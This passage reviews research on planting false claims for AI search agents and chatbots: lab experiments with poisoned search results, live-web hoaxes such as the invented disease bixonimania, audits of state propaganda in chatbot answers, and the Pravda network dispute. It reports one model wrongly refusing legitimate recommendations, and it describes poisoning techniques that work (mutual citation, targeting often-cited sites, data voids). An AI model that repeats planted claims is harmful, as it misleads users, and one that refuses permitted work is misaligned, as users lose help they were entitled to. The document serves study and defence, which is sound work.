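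A better explanation is how easily the agent can find a competing answer. *DRNOISE* tested this directly with GPT-5.4, which switched to the false answer on 84.0% of the questions it had previously got right. When the researchers replaced some of the records with a report that stated the true answer outright, the rate fell to 35.8%. When they gave the model all the relevant records, so it did not have to search, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly despite the false summary.

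The other experiments mostly fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues left at least seven of the ten search results untouched, and those pages contained real products to recommend. Yang and colleagues removed the right answer altogether. Many of the false conclusions from Zhu and colleagues concern things that don't exist, such as a made-up software setting, and hardly anyone publishes a page to say that such a thing doesn't exist. *Synthetic Web* fits less well, because in its example four accurate articles state the fine plainly, but the planted article also gives reasons to disregard the usual figure.

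Agents may also fail to find the competing answer because they stop too soon. With the false summary present, GPT-5.4 reduced its searches in *DRNOISE* from 7.1 to 4.5 per question, and the number of questions for which it found a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16. In the paper's simple model of this, an agent needs *m* more searches to refute a false claim and has a probability *s* of stopping before each one. If it accepts the claim whenever it stops early, the chance of a false answer is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*. With a 20% chance of stopping before each search and five searches to go, that is 67%, even for an agent that always answers correctly once it has the evidence. In two of the *DRNOISE* runs that the researchers examined closely, however, the agent gave the false answer even though it had already retrieved records that refuted it.

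A model's training can also supply a competing answer. This helped only a little in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where adoption was 56.4% on questions a model could answer from memory and 68.0% overall. Training may matter more for recommendations. GPT-5.4-mini was presumably trained on text about the established password managers, but probably on much less about add-ons for new AI agents. When Chen and colleagues fabricated such add-ons in a follow-up test, it recommended them in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none, so unfamiliarity does not affect every model in the same way.

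Another reason recommendations may be easier to defend than facts is that several products can be good answers to the same question, so an agent can ignore an unknown brand without deciding that any page is false. A question about the opening date of Harrowmere Bridge has one right answer, so the agent has to choose. The subject also matters, since pages that cited one another succeeded in 65.7% of consumer technology cases but only 18.2% of finance cases. No experiment has presented the same false claim both as a recommendation and as a factual answer, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between recommendations and facts comes from the type of question.

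### The number and rank of false pages

Chen and colleagues found that the adoption rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three, when the agreeing pages came from different kinds of source. Repeating the same page had little effect. Zhu and colleagues found much less change across their six open-source combinations of agent and model, where the mean rate was 54.7% with one document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

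The choice of model may account for part of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the number of sources only on Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini Deep Research, the only Gemini system in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, also responded to extra documents. Its adoption rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off. The comparison is imperfect because Zhu and colleagues could not alter Google's search results and supplied the documents as local files instead, which an agent might treat differently from web pages.

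The two studies also differed in how varied their pages were. Chen and colleagues used sources such as an institutional report, a news article and a forum discussion. By default, Zhu and colleagues used documents that all looked like papers from prestigious institutions and contained the same figures. A second document of this kind may add little to the first.

In the Chen experiment, the variety of the planted pages seems to have persuaded Gemini 3 Flash, rather than the reduced number of real pages in its search results. Each planted page replaced a real result, but so did repeated copies of a single page, which did not raise adoption in the same way. The model seems to have discounted obvious copies but not pages whose common origin was hidden, although neither kind adds much evidence.

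Both teams found that a document's position in the search results made little difference. Zhu and colleagues report adoption rates of 66.2% with the documents at the front of the list, 65.5% with them spread through it and 64.5% with them at the back. For three agreeing pages, Chen and colleagues report 77.3% at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only about 44 cases per position, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

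*Synthetic Web* cannot show whether an article's rank in the search results affects how much agents rely on it, because its false article always appeared at the top. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents rely too heavily on the first result, but they did not test this hypothesis. Their agents saw only titles and short extracts until they opened an article, so position could have influenced which articles they read. Rank also matters because an agent may never see a page that a search engine leaves out of its first results, but none of these tests measures that effect.

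### Defences when the agent answers

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to check its sources. All four teams that tested this found that it lowered adoption on average, but none found that it solved the problem.

| Defence | Adoption rate without it | Adoption rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Security instructions, three models (Chen and colleagues) | 17.4% to 31.4% | 6.1% to 24.6% |
| Instruction to verify claims, DeerFlow (Zhu and colleagues) | 60% to 76% | 37% to 57% |
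| Second checking agent, DeerFlow (Zhu and colleagues) | 60% to 76% | 20% to 58% |
| Instruction to check conflicts with more searches (Yang and colleagues) | 75.4% | 70.0% |
| General instruction to verify evidence (*DRNOISE*) | 84.0% | 69.1% |

*DRNOISE* achieved a much larger reduction, to about 20%, by instructing the agent to distinguish summaries from underlying records. Those instructions described the exact trap the researchers had set, but a developer will seldom know in advance what form a false page will take. In the Chen experiment, security instructions eliminated adoption from hidden text on Gemini 3 Flash but did nothing against pages that cited one another.

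Telling an agent to search again helps only if the new search can find better information. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, this instruction helped modestly, but every further search returned altered results. It could probably help more on a web where most pages are accurate.

The second checking agent has a similar weakness. It takes a finished report, searches for evidence on each important claim, and corrects or removes those it cannot support. But Zhu and colleagues gave it the same contaminated search results as the original agent, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation. Using both defences lowered adoption to as little as 15% with one model. With Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62%, slightly higher than with either defence alone.

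Reliability labels had a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues attached a label to each altered result and told six models to take it into account. The mean adoption rate was 75.4% with no label, 74.9% with a "High" label and 70.3% with a "Low" label. Rates varied only from 71.1% to 72.4% when the results were attributed to Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X. In *DRNOISE*, by contrast, presenting the false claim as an anonymous forum post reduced adoption from 84.0% to 54.3%. The post was also worded more tentatively, and the agent could find accurate records, which were not available in the label experiment.

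Labels also require somebody to know which sources are unreliable. The tourist office at Harrowmere would probably be labeled reliable, and that label would also apply to the wrong date it gave.

Yang and colleagues also trained models further on pairs of answers, rewarding the answer that did not follow the false results. The largest reduction was less than five points, and the model that achieved it also became slightly less accurate when its search results were correct.

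Agents would still make some errors even if they detected every false page. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gave agents true evidence about a question close to the user's, and they sometimes gave the answer to that question instead. For example, a system asked when a bridge opened might give the date it was repaired. Telling the agents to check the evidence against the exact terms of the question made this error less common but did not prevent it.

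### The cost of rejecting true sources

An agent could reach an adoption rate of zero by rejecting everything it read, so a useful defence must also let it accept accurate pages.

Yang and colleagues measured this by testing the same instructions with correct search results. Telling agents to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of false answers by 7.8 points, the largest reduction among the three instructions for web search, but also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct answer, this instruction would reduce total errors only if about 30% or more of searches returned false results of this kind. Telling agents to check conflicts with more searches reduced adoption by 5.4 points without lowering accuracy, so it looks like the better choice for ordinary use.

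Chen and colleagues found a more extreme case with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that had adopted none of their false recommendations. They asked it to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant, for ten high-stakes tasks. With clean search results, Claude gave no useful answers, and in eight of the ten cases it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer every time. When the researchers planted pages about a fabricated add-on, Claude still refused in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini always recommended the fabricated add-on and gave the command to install it.

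Claude's rejections depended partly on the stakes. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the add-on would read information, such as flight prices, but not act on it, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in 75% of those cases. In 11 clean tests with other software, Claude wrongly rejected nothing, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues did not measure wrongful rejections in their main experiment, so it is unclear how many sound recommendations the most resistant models also rejected there.

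## False claims planted on the live web

A few researchers and journalists have published false claims on the live web and then asked public chatbots about them. Unlike in the laboratory tests, a real search engine or crawler has to find the page first, and the experimenters have much less control over what happens next.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students where language models get their information. She invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. She mentioned it in online posts in March 2024, then uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed. The studies appeared on 26 April and 6 May.

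In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher who invented the disease describes the clues she left for human readers. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "the Lying Loser", and both his university and its city are fictitious. She wrote in the methods section that the whole paper is made up. The acknowledgements mention the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funder is the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The name of the disease is also wrong, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

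The abstract of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), is more convincing. It describes a randomised trial with fifty participants, some of whom spent twelve hours a day under blue light for four weeks. It gives the wavelength as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red rather than blue, but few readers would notice the error. A system that read only the abstract could have missed the confession in the methods section.

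Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disease as real. According to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, Microsoft's Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and advised seeing an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity, an AI search product, put the prevalence at one in 90,000 people. Osmanovic Thunström also described symptoms to a chatbot without naming the disease. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and said she spent long hours at a screen.

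The medical wording may have helped. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, who ran 3.4 million prompts on 20 language models. Existing safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

The preprints also misled people. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition linked to blue light. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026, after the journal *Nature* asked about it. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to accept the disease as real. That is plausible, since the *Cureus* paper looked like an independent source but relied on the preprint.

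Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, citing *Nature*, reports that chatbots gave conflicting answers about the disease in March 2026. Perplexity still described it as emerging, while ChatGPT answered that it was probably made up or fringe. *Nature* published its account of the hoax in April. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it.

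### One page about hot dogs

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, ran a simpler test in early 2026. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip that people were changing chatbots' answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. He then published an article about the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists on his personal site, which gets little traffic. The article ranked Germain first and based this ranking on an invented contest in South Dakota.

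ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results all repeated the claim. Germain had chosen a subject on which he had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for it show a flat line.

Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reports that an update enforcing those policies began in June 2026, but that Google had not explained how it would detect such manipulation. Detection can be hard because a false sentence on an ordinary page can look just like honest advice.

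### Planted claims in larger numbers

A single hoax is weak evidence of how often the method works, partly because a journalist would probably not write about a false page that had no effect. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search products about five times a day for each subject and reported the failures too.

The researchers first asked the products 120 questions and recorded which websites the answers cited. They then published 27 articles on nine of the sites that the products tended to cite and that let ordinary users post. The articles covered an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years.

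Each article contained distinctive false details, such as a 94.7% reduction in bubbles in a fuel tank. Before publishing, the researchers checked that neither the AI products nor ordinary web searches returned these details.

| Subject | Products that cited a planted article | Answers that cited one | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
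| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table count only answers given on or after the day a product first cited an article on the subject. The figures for the invented concept fall to roughly 40% and 20% when they cover the whole week and include products that never cited such an article. Across all three subjects, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

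These are not adoption rates, because Liu and colleagues did not judge whether the answers endorsed the claims.

A second round tested ten new made-up subjects, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show. Nine appeared in at least one answer. The tenth, a scented storage box, did not, apparently because the products misread its name. Planted details appeared in 28.8% of 2,100 answers. DeepSeek's search product never cited any of the ten.

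The choice of website mattered a great deal. For five little-known travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a site that AI products often cite and a matching article on a site that they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site had more effect every time. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles to get any response, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog got none within a week.

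Germain needed only one page on a personal site. No other pages covered his subject, whereas the destinations were real places. Search engines may also have already indexed his site. Nobody has tested which difference matters more.

### Subjects without a true page

Together, these tests show that a false claim can get from an ordinary web page into the answers of several major products, sometimes quickly. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research method, and the firm published 13 posts within half an hour. An hour later, ByteDance's Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't measure how often such firms succeed.

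Nearly all these claims were about subjects on which few reliable pages exist, known as data voids. No medical reference explained that bixonimania is not a disease, because nobody had heard of it. Audits of chatbots have found similar gaps in political news.

The real debate about programmers is the best evidence on subjects people have already written about, and planted details rarely appeared there. That fits the laboratory finding that agents resist a false claim better when they can easily find a competing answer. But the three subjects also differed in other ways, including the kinds of question the researchers asked. If only one or two other pages gave the opening date of Harrowmere Bridge, agents would probably repeat a false date more often than a false claim about programmers, but less often than one about the Cactus Gravity Protocol.

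Field tests also cannot measure what share of everyday answers are false, because the experimenters choose both the claim and the question. The question may be one that hardly anyone asks, such as which technology journalist eats the most hot dogs.

### Training or retrieval?

Osmanovic Thunström believes that bixonimania entered the chatbots through Common Crawl, and therefore through training. This is unlikely for the earliest answers, because Copilot described the disease within about two months of the first posts, and developers usually need longer than that to release a model trained on a new crawl. Retrieval is a simpler explanation. Either route is possible for answers from 2025 or 2026, since the preprints had been online long enough for developers to train new models on them.

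The same reasoning applies to Germain's test. The claim spread too fast for training to explain it, although the security expert Bruce Schneier titled his blog post about the test *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). In the comments, a reader posted an account by the chatbot Grok that puts the delay at about 24 hours.

Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence, because the answers linked to the planted pages. Also, 73 of the 75 answers with a planted detail came on or after the day the product first cited an article on that subject, a pattern that training would not produce. An answer without a link may still have drawn on a planted page, because a product can read a page without citing it.

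Anyone who plants a false claim on their own website can keep a dated log of visits. If ChatGPT-User fetches the page seconds before ChatGPT repeats the claim, the claim almost certainly came through retrieval. If GPTBot visited a year earlier, the claim could have come from training. The log misses cases where the search engine used a stored copy, and preprint servers do not normally share their logs with authors.

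Switching off search and memory is a better way to test whether a model learned a planted claim in training. If the model still gives details of the claim, they probably come from its weights. The question should ask for something the model could not guess. A model that had never been trained on the word "bixonimania" might make up a disease to match it, but it would be unlikely to come up with twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. If the model doesn't give the details, the result is harder to interpret, because a model may have learned a claim and still not recall it in response to a particular question.

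Researchers can also compare two versions of a model, one whose training text ends before the page appeared and one whose training text ends later. If only the newer version can give the details with search switched off, it probably learned them in training. This comparison works only if researchers know which model is answering, and that is not always obvious when a reseller provides access. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by which obscure facts they consistently get right or wrong. Of the 28 services it checked on six platforms, seven gave answers that did not match the model they were supposed to offer.

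Any of these methods would be stronger if some of the invented claims, chosen at random, were never published. Suppose a team invents 100 claims and publishes 50. If a model without search later gives the key detail for ten of the published claims and two of the unpublished ones, lucky guesses probably explain about two of the ten.

### The ethics of planting falsehoods

People who use a public chatbot have not agreed to take part in an experiment. In the bixonimania experiment, they might have been looking for help with a real eye problem. Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients beforehand and tried to make the hoax as harmless as she could. She expected the obvious jokes to alert human readers, but at least one set of authors and reviewers missed them. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists the experiment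 in a database of AI incidents and hazards.

Germain's subject was much safer, and according to Grok, the real colleagues in his ranking had given permission. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety as subjects. They deleted their posts within four weeks of each phase, asked the products about the subjects again afterwards, and reported their findings to all ten companies, six of which acknowledged the report.

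Their travel articles are harder to defend. The researchers say the articles avoided safety and medical claims, yet their own summary mentions toxic gas, polluted coastal water and camping close to a lava lake. The places were real, so a traveller could have relied on this information.

Deleting a planted page does not remove everything that came from it. In one experiment, Doubao kept citing deleted articles for the remaining four days of the test. The researchers could only ask for the marketing firm's 13 posts to be removed, because they did not control the accounts that published them. If Common Crawl has archived a planted page, a new model may learn the claim from the archive after the experimenters have stopped checking.

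Simulation avoids most of these problems. According to Search Engine Journal, researchers at Cornell Tech tested three open-source research agents without touching the live web. They added about 13 words to pages that the agents often retrieved. In 38% to 51% of the sessions that retrieved such a page, the agent's report named the planted entity. For the commercial research tools from OpenAI and Google, the researchers recorded only which kinds of site the tools cited, because a real test would have meant planting text on public pages. They therefore did not measure how often the commercial tools would have repeated the text.

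### When the hoax becomes news

A field test is hard to repeat once people have heard about it. Anyone who searches for bixonimania now finds articles about the hoax, so a chatbot can give the right answer by repeating them. When the reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok about hot dogs in late February 2026, it explained that Germain's article was a deliberate fake and that other chatbots had repeated it as fact. That answer shows that Grok could find or recall the news coverage, but not whether it would have repeated the original page's claims without that coverage.

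About a month after *Nature*'s feature, ChatGPT told the Hindustan Times columnist that it did not recognise bixonimania and that the word might be a typo, slang or a joke. The columnist concluded that the system had "wised up", but ChatGPT probably answered without searching, since an up-to-date search would have turned up the hoax. If so, the model had apparently not learned about the disease in training, or could not recall it. The earlier false answers may then have depended on search, and the same model might still repeat claims from a fake preprint about a different disease.

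Coverage cannot explain every change, because ChatGPT's answers already expressed doubt in March, before the feature appeared. A newer model may have detected the clues in the preprints. To find out whether chatbots have become more likely to question false claims, researchers would have to plant new ones of similar quality and keep them secret until the test is over.

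## Audits of public chatbots and AI search summaries

Auditors ask public AI products about claims that are already circulating. Because they do not have to plant claims themselves, they can test important subjects such as wars and elections.

### Falsehoods spread by governments

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested six chatbots that had web access. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The auditors wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one about whether the event had happened and a leading one that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

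Reviewers checked whether each answer opened with an accurate reply or a challenge to the false premise, accurately analysed the premise or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. They classed answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise about the monastery.

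Some answers mixed a false story with a useful warning. When the auditors asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, and the story came from a video impersonating the publication. Meta AI added only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks.

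The auditors also checked the first page of ordinary results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. For this comparison, an AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the story at all, and a results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though this rule favors search engines. A single background article lets a whole results page pass, even if the user clicks on something else.

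The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. They usually debunked the stories, but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. However, the three did not answer the same questions. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 queries and Bing for fewer than 15, so a few difficult stories could have lowered Bing's score considerably.

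Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links. Google is right that the questions are rare. NewsGuard chose these stories because they are false, so its results can be used to compare products that received the same questions, but not to estimate how often everyday answers are wrong. The links may help less than Google suggests, because people who see a summary click less. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

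The sample is also too small to rank the six chatbots reliably. If a chatbot debunks the false story in 75% of its 30 answers, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 87%. The real uncertainty is larger because the questions come in pairs about the same story.

State-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, or the stories it failed to debunk may have been ones that few other outlets had covered.

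### Errors before and after a correction

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, then asked again after publishing its fact checks. Multiple chatbots gave false information before and after publication. A search could have found the published fact checks, so a chatbot that was still wrong must have skipped the search, missed the relevant page or disregarded it.

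For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact put the same 22 everyday questions to leading chatbots daily for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive subjects.

The errors were mostly out-of-date facts and missing qualifications, such as a rule for one part of the UK presented as if it applied everywhere. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that on 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly support as £8.86, a rate that the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. These answers had once been correct, and the pages they came from may have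 been accurate when they were written.

Gemini made a different kind of error when the fact checkers asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and answered 12,210, which still included the arrivals on 1 August. Both source figures were accurate, so the error came from how Gemini combined them.

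Several chatbots also changed their answers from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, they sometimes gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and sometimes 2022. An auditor who asked only once could have marked the same chatbot right or wrong depending on the day.

### News and elections

In 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions in a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. According to MLex's *AI chatbots significantly wrong on news almost half the time*, 81% of the answers had some error and 45% had a significant issue. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. The 45% so includes many answers that got the facts largely right but had problems with sourcing, context or separating fact from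 opinion.

Many factual errors concerned recent changes in who held a position. One chatbot identified Olaf Scholz as the German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* describes an answer in which Copilot gave the correct date of Pope Francis's death but still called him the current pope. Copilot had evidently found the news of his death but did not use it to update who was pope.

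The broadcasters gave the chatbots access to their content for the test. Many reputable news sites block AI crawlers, so the chatbots may have had better material than they do in ordinary use.

In 2026, Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news topics. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. If the 90% includes all the answers with factual errors, more than half of the election answers failed only on bias or sources, which are harder to judge objectively than a date or a vote count.

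### Refusing or searching

Refusals to answer kept chatbots' error rates down in 2024. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims about the news in August 2024 and again in August 2025. The Decoder reports that the share of answers repeating the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* attributes the change to developers letting chatbots answer more questions and giving them access to the web.

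The rest of the answers were debunks, which also rose, from 51% to 65%. If the chatbots handled the questions they already answered exactly as before, the 31 percentage points of former refusals became 17 points of repeated falsehoods and 14 points of debunks. On these questions, answering instead of refusing helped users only if a debunk does at least 1.2 times as much good as a repeated falsehood does harm.

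The balance looks better for ordinary questions. If a chatbot would be right 95% of the time on questions it used to refuse, answering them is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. The claims NewsGuard tested were all false and were chosen because they were spreading. Searching is most dangerous for claims like these, and refusing to answer does the least harm. During breaking news, a false story may be online for hours or days before anyone publishes a correction.

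This explanation does not fit Perplexity, which was already a search product in August 2024, when it debunked every claim and refused none. A year later, it repeated 47% of the new claims. Those claims may have been harder to debunk, the web may have contained more false pages about them, or Perplexity's developers may have changed something else.

The scores for individual chatbots are also based on few answers. They ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. Every figure The Decoder gives matches a whole number of answers out of 30, which suggests that each chatbot was scored on 30 answers. If so, Claude's 10% and Gemini's 17% differ by two answers.

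### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, with at least 207 provably false claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. According to DW's *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?* (2025), NewsGuard asked about 15 false claims in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in the role of somebody who wants to spread it. The chatbots debunked the claims 48.22% of the time, according to the report as quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*.

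NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately feeding AI systems, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Some of the sites have only about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with more than 14.4 million visits for the state broadcaster RT, so human readers do not seem to be the main audience. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, had also told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. Sadeghi (2026), who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, repeats this account of the network's aim in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*.

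This is reasonable evidence of intent, but it does not show that the plan worked. Propagandists also have reasons to exaggerate their reach, such as justifying their budgets.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three covered well-known claims, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and five matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

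The well-known claims explain little of the gap between 5% and 33%. Even if all 21 false answers came from the other ten questions, the rate on those would be only 7%, and if all 21 came from the five NewsGuard questions, it would be 13%. The phrasing probably mattered more, because Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

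In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard responds to researchers who get different results by explaining that its auditors test claims in the month they are spreading, and that chatbots improve as debunks appear. An article from UTS (2025), an Australian university, gives this some support. When its author tried two of the NewsGuard questions on ChatGPT and Copilot in November 2025, both chatbots called the claims false. But the claims in the March audit had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, so many were already old when NewsGuard tested them, and the April test followed only weeks later.

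### Flooding or missing coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. All 34 appeared in answers to the NewsGuard questions or about the obscure stories, and none in answers about the well-known claims, which many reputable outlets had covered. They argue that if the network had thoroughly infiltrated the chatbots, Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

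The evidence is stronger for citations than for false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of them and never cited the network, while Copilot cited it 28 times, usually without endorsing the claim. Gemini may have found the claims elsewhere, learned them in training or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing unlikely because several chatbots supported falsehoods on the same questions, but they did not test whether it happened.

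Deliberate seeding can also exploit data voids. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, says grooming may target data voids, and Lawfare describes how stories can fill such a gap after fringe outlets repeatedly use the same unusual terms. Riddle sees no contradiction between the two sets of findings. Alyukov and colleagues, however, point out that the network translates almost everything its sources publish, whereas a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects.

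The two sides partly mean different things by grooming. In a report passage quoted by Meduza (2025), NewsGuard accuses the network of infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Alyukov and colleagues test grooming mainly as an attempt to get into training data. If a chatbot finds a Pravda page by searching for an obscure subject, that counts for NewsGuard's view and against theirs, although both sides would describe the event in the same way.

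Researchers would have to vary the number of reliable pages about a claim independently of the number of Pravda pages to separate the effects of missing coverage and flooding. If missing coverage is what matters, answers should improve when a reliable page appears, even if the network keeps publishing. An obscure falsehood on one site should also mislead chatbots about as often as an equally obscure one on 100 Pravda sites. If flooding matters, the falsehood on 100 sites should mislead them more often.

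Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR's report on his working paper. This suggests that the number of questionable sources may matter as well as the shortage of reliable ones, but subjects with many false pages and few good ones may also differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

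Studying the effect of fact checks is closer to an experiment, because a fact check adds a reliable page while the false pages stay online. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* covers 2,268 answers from four models about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. Even one published fact check could move a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it. This result supports the data void explanation, provided the fact-checked claims had not also attracted more news coverage.

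A more direct test would be to run a search agent twice on the same questions, once with every Pravda page removed from its results. If its answers stayed the same, the network would not be their immediate cause. But this test would not account for pages that had copied the network's content, and it could not establish anybody's intentions.

Which explanation is correct affects what developers should do. Blocking Pravda sites is an obvious response to flooding, but new domains keep appearing, and the same falsehoods also appear in the state media and influencers' posts that the network copies. By August 2025, according to The Decoder, Copilot was citing the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK. Publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects would help under either explanation, but someone has to identify those subjects first.

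### Whether the cited page supports the claim

In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis checked whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support the overviews' claims. They ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an overview. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

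| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Not mentioned on any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |

The last three groups make up 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine. One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another mentioned a Coachella ticket seller that none of its sources named, though that claim may still be true.

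Some of the 11% comes from the method. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites, which the overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers fetched them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category matched their sources, compared with 95% in health.

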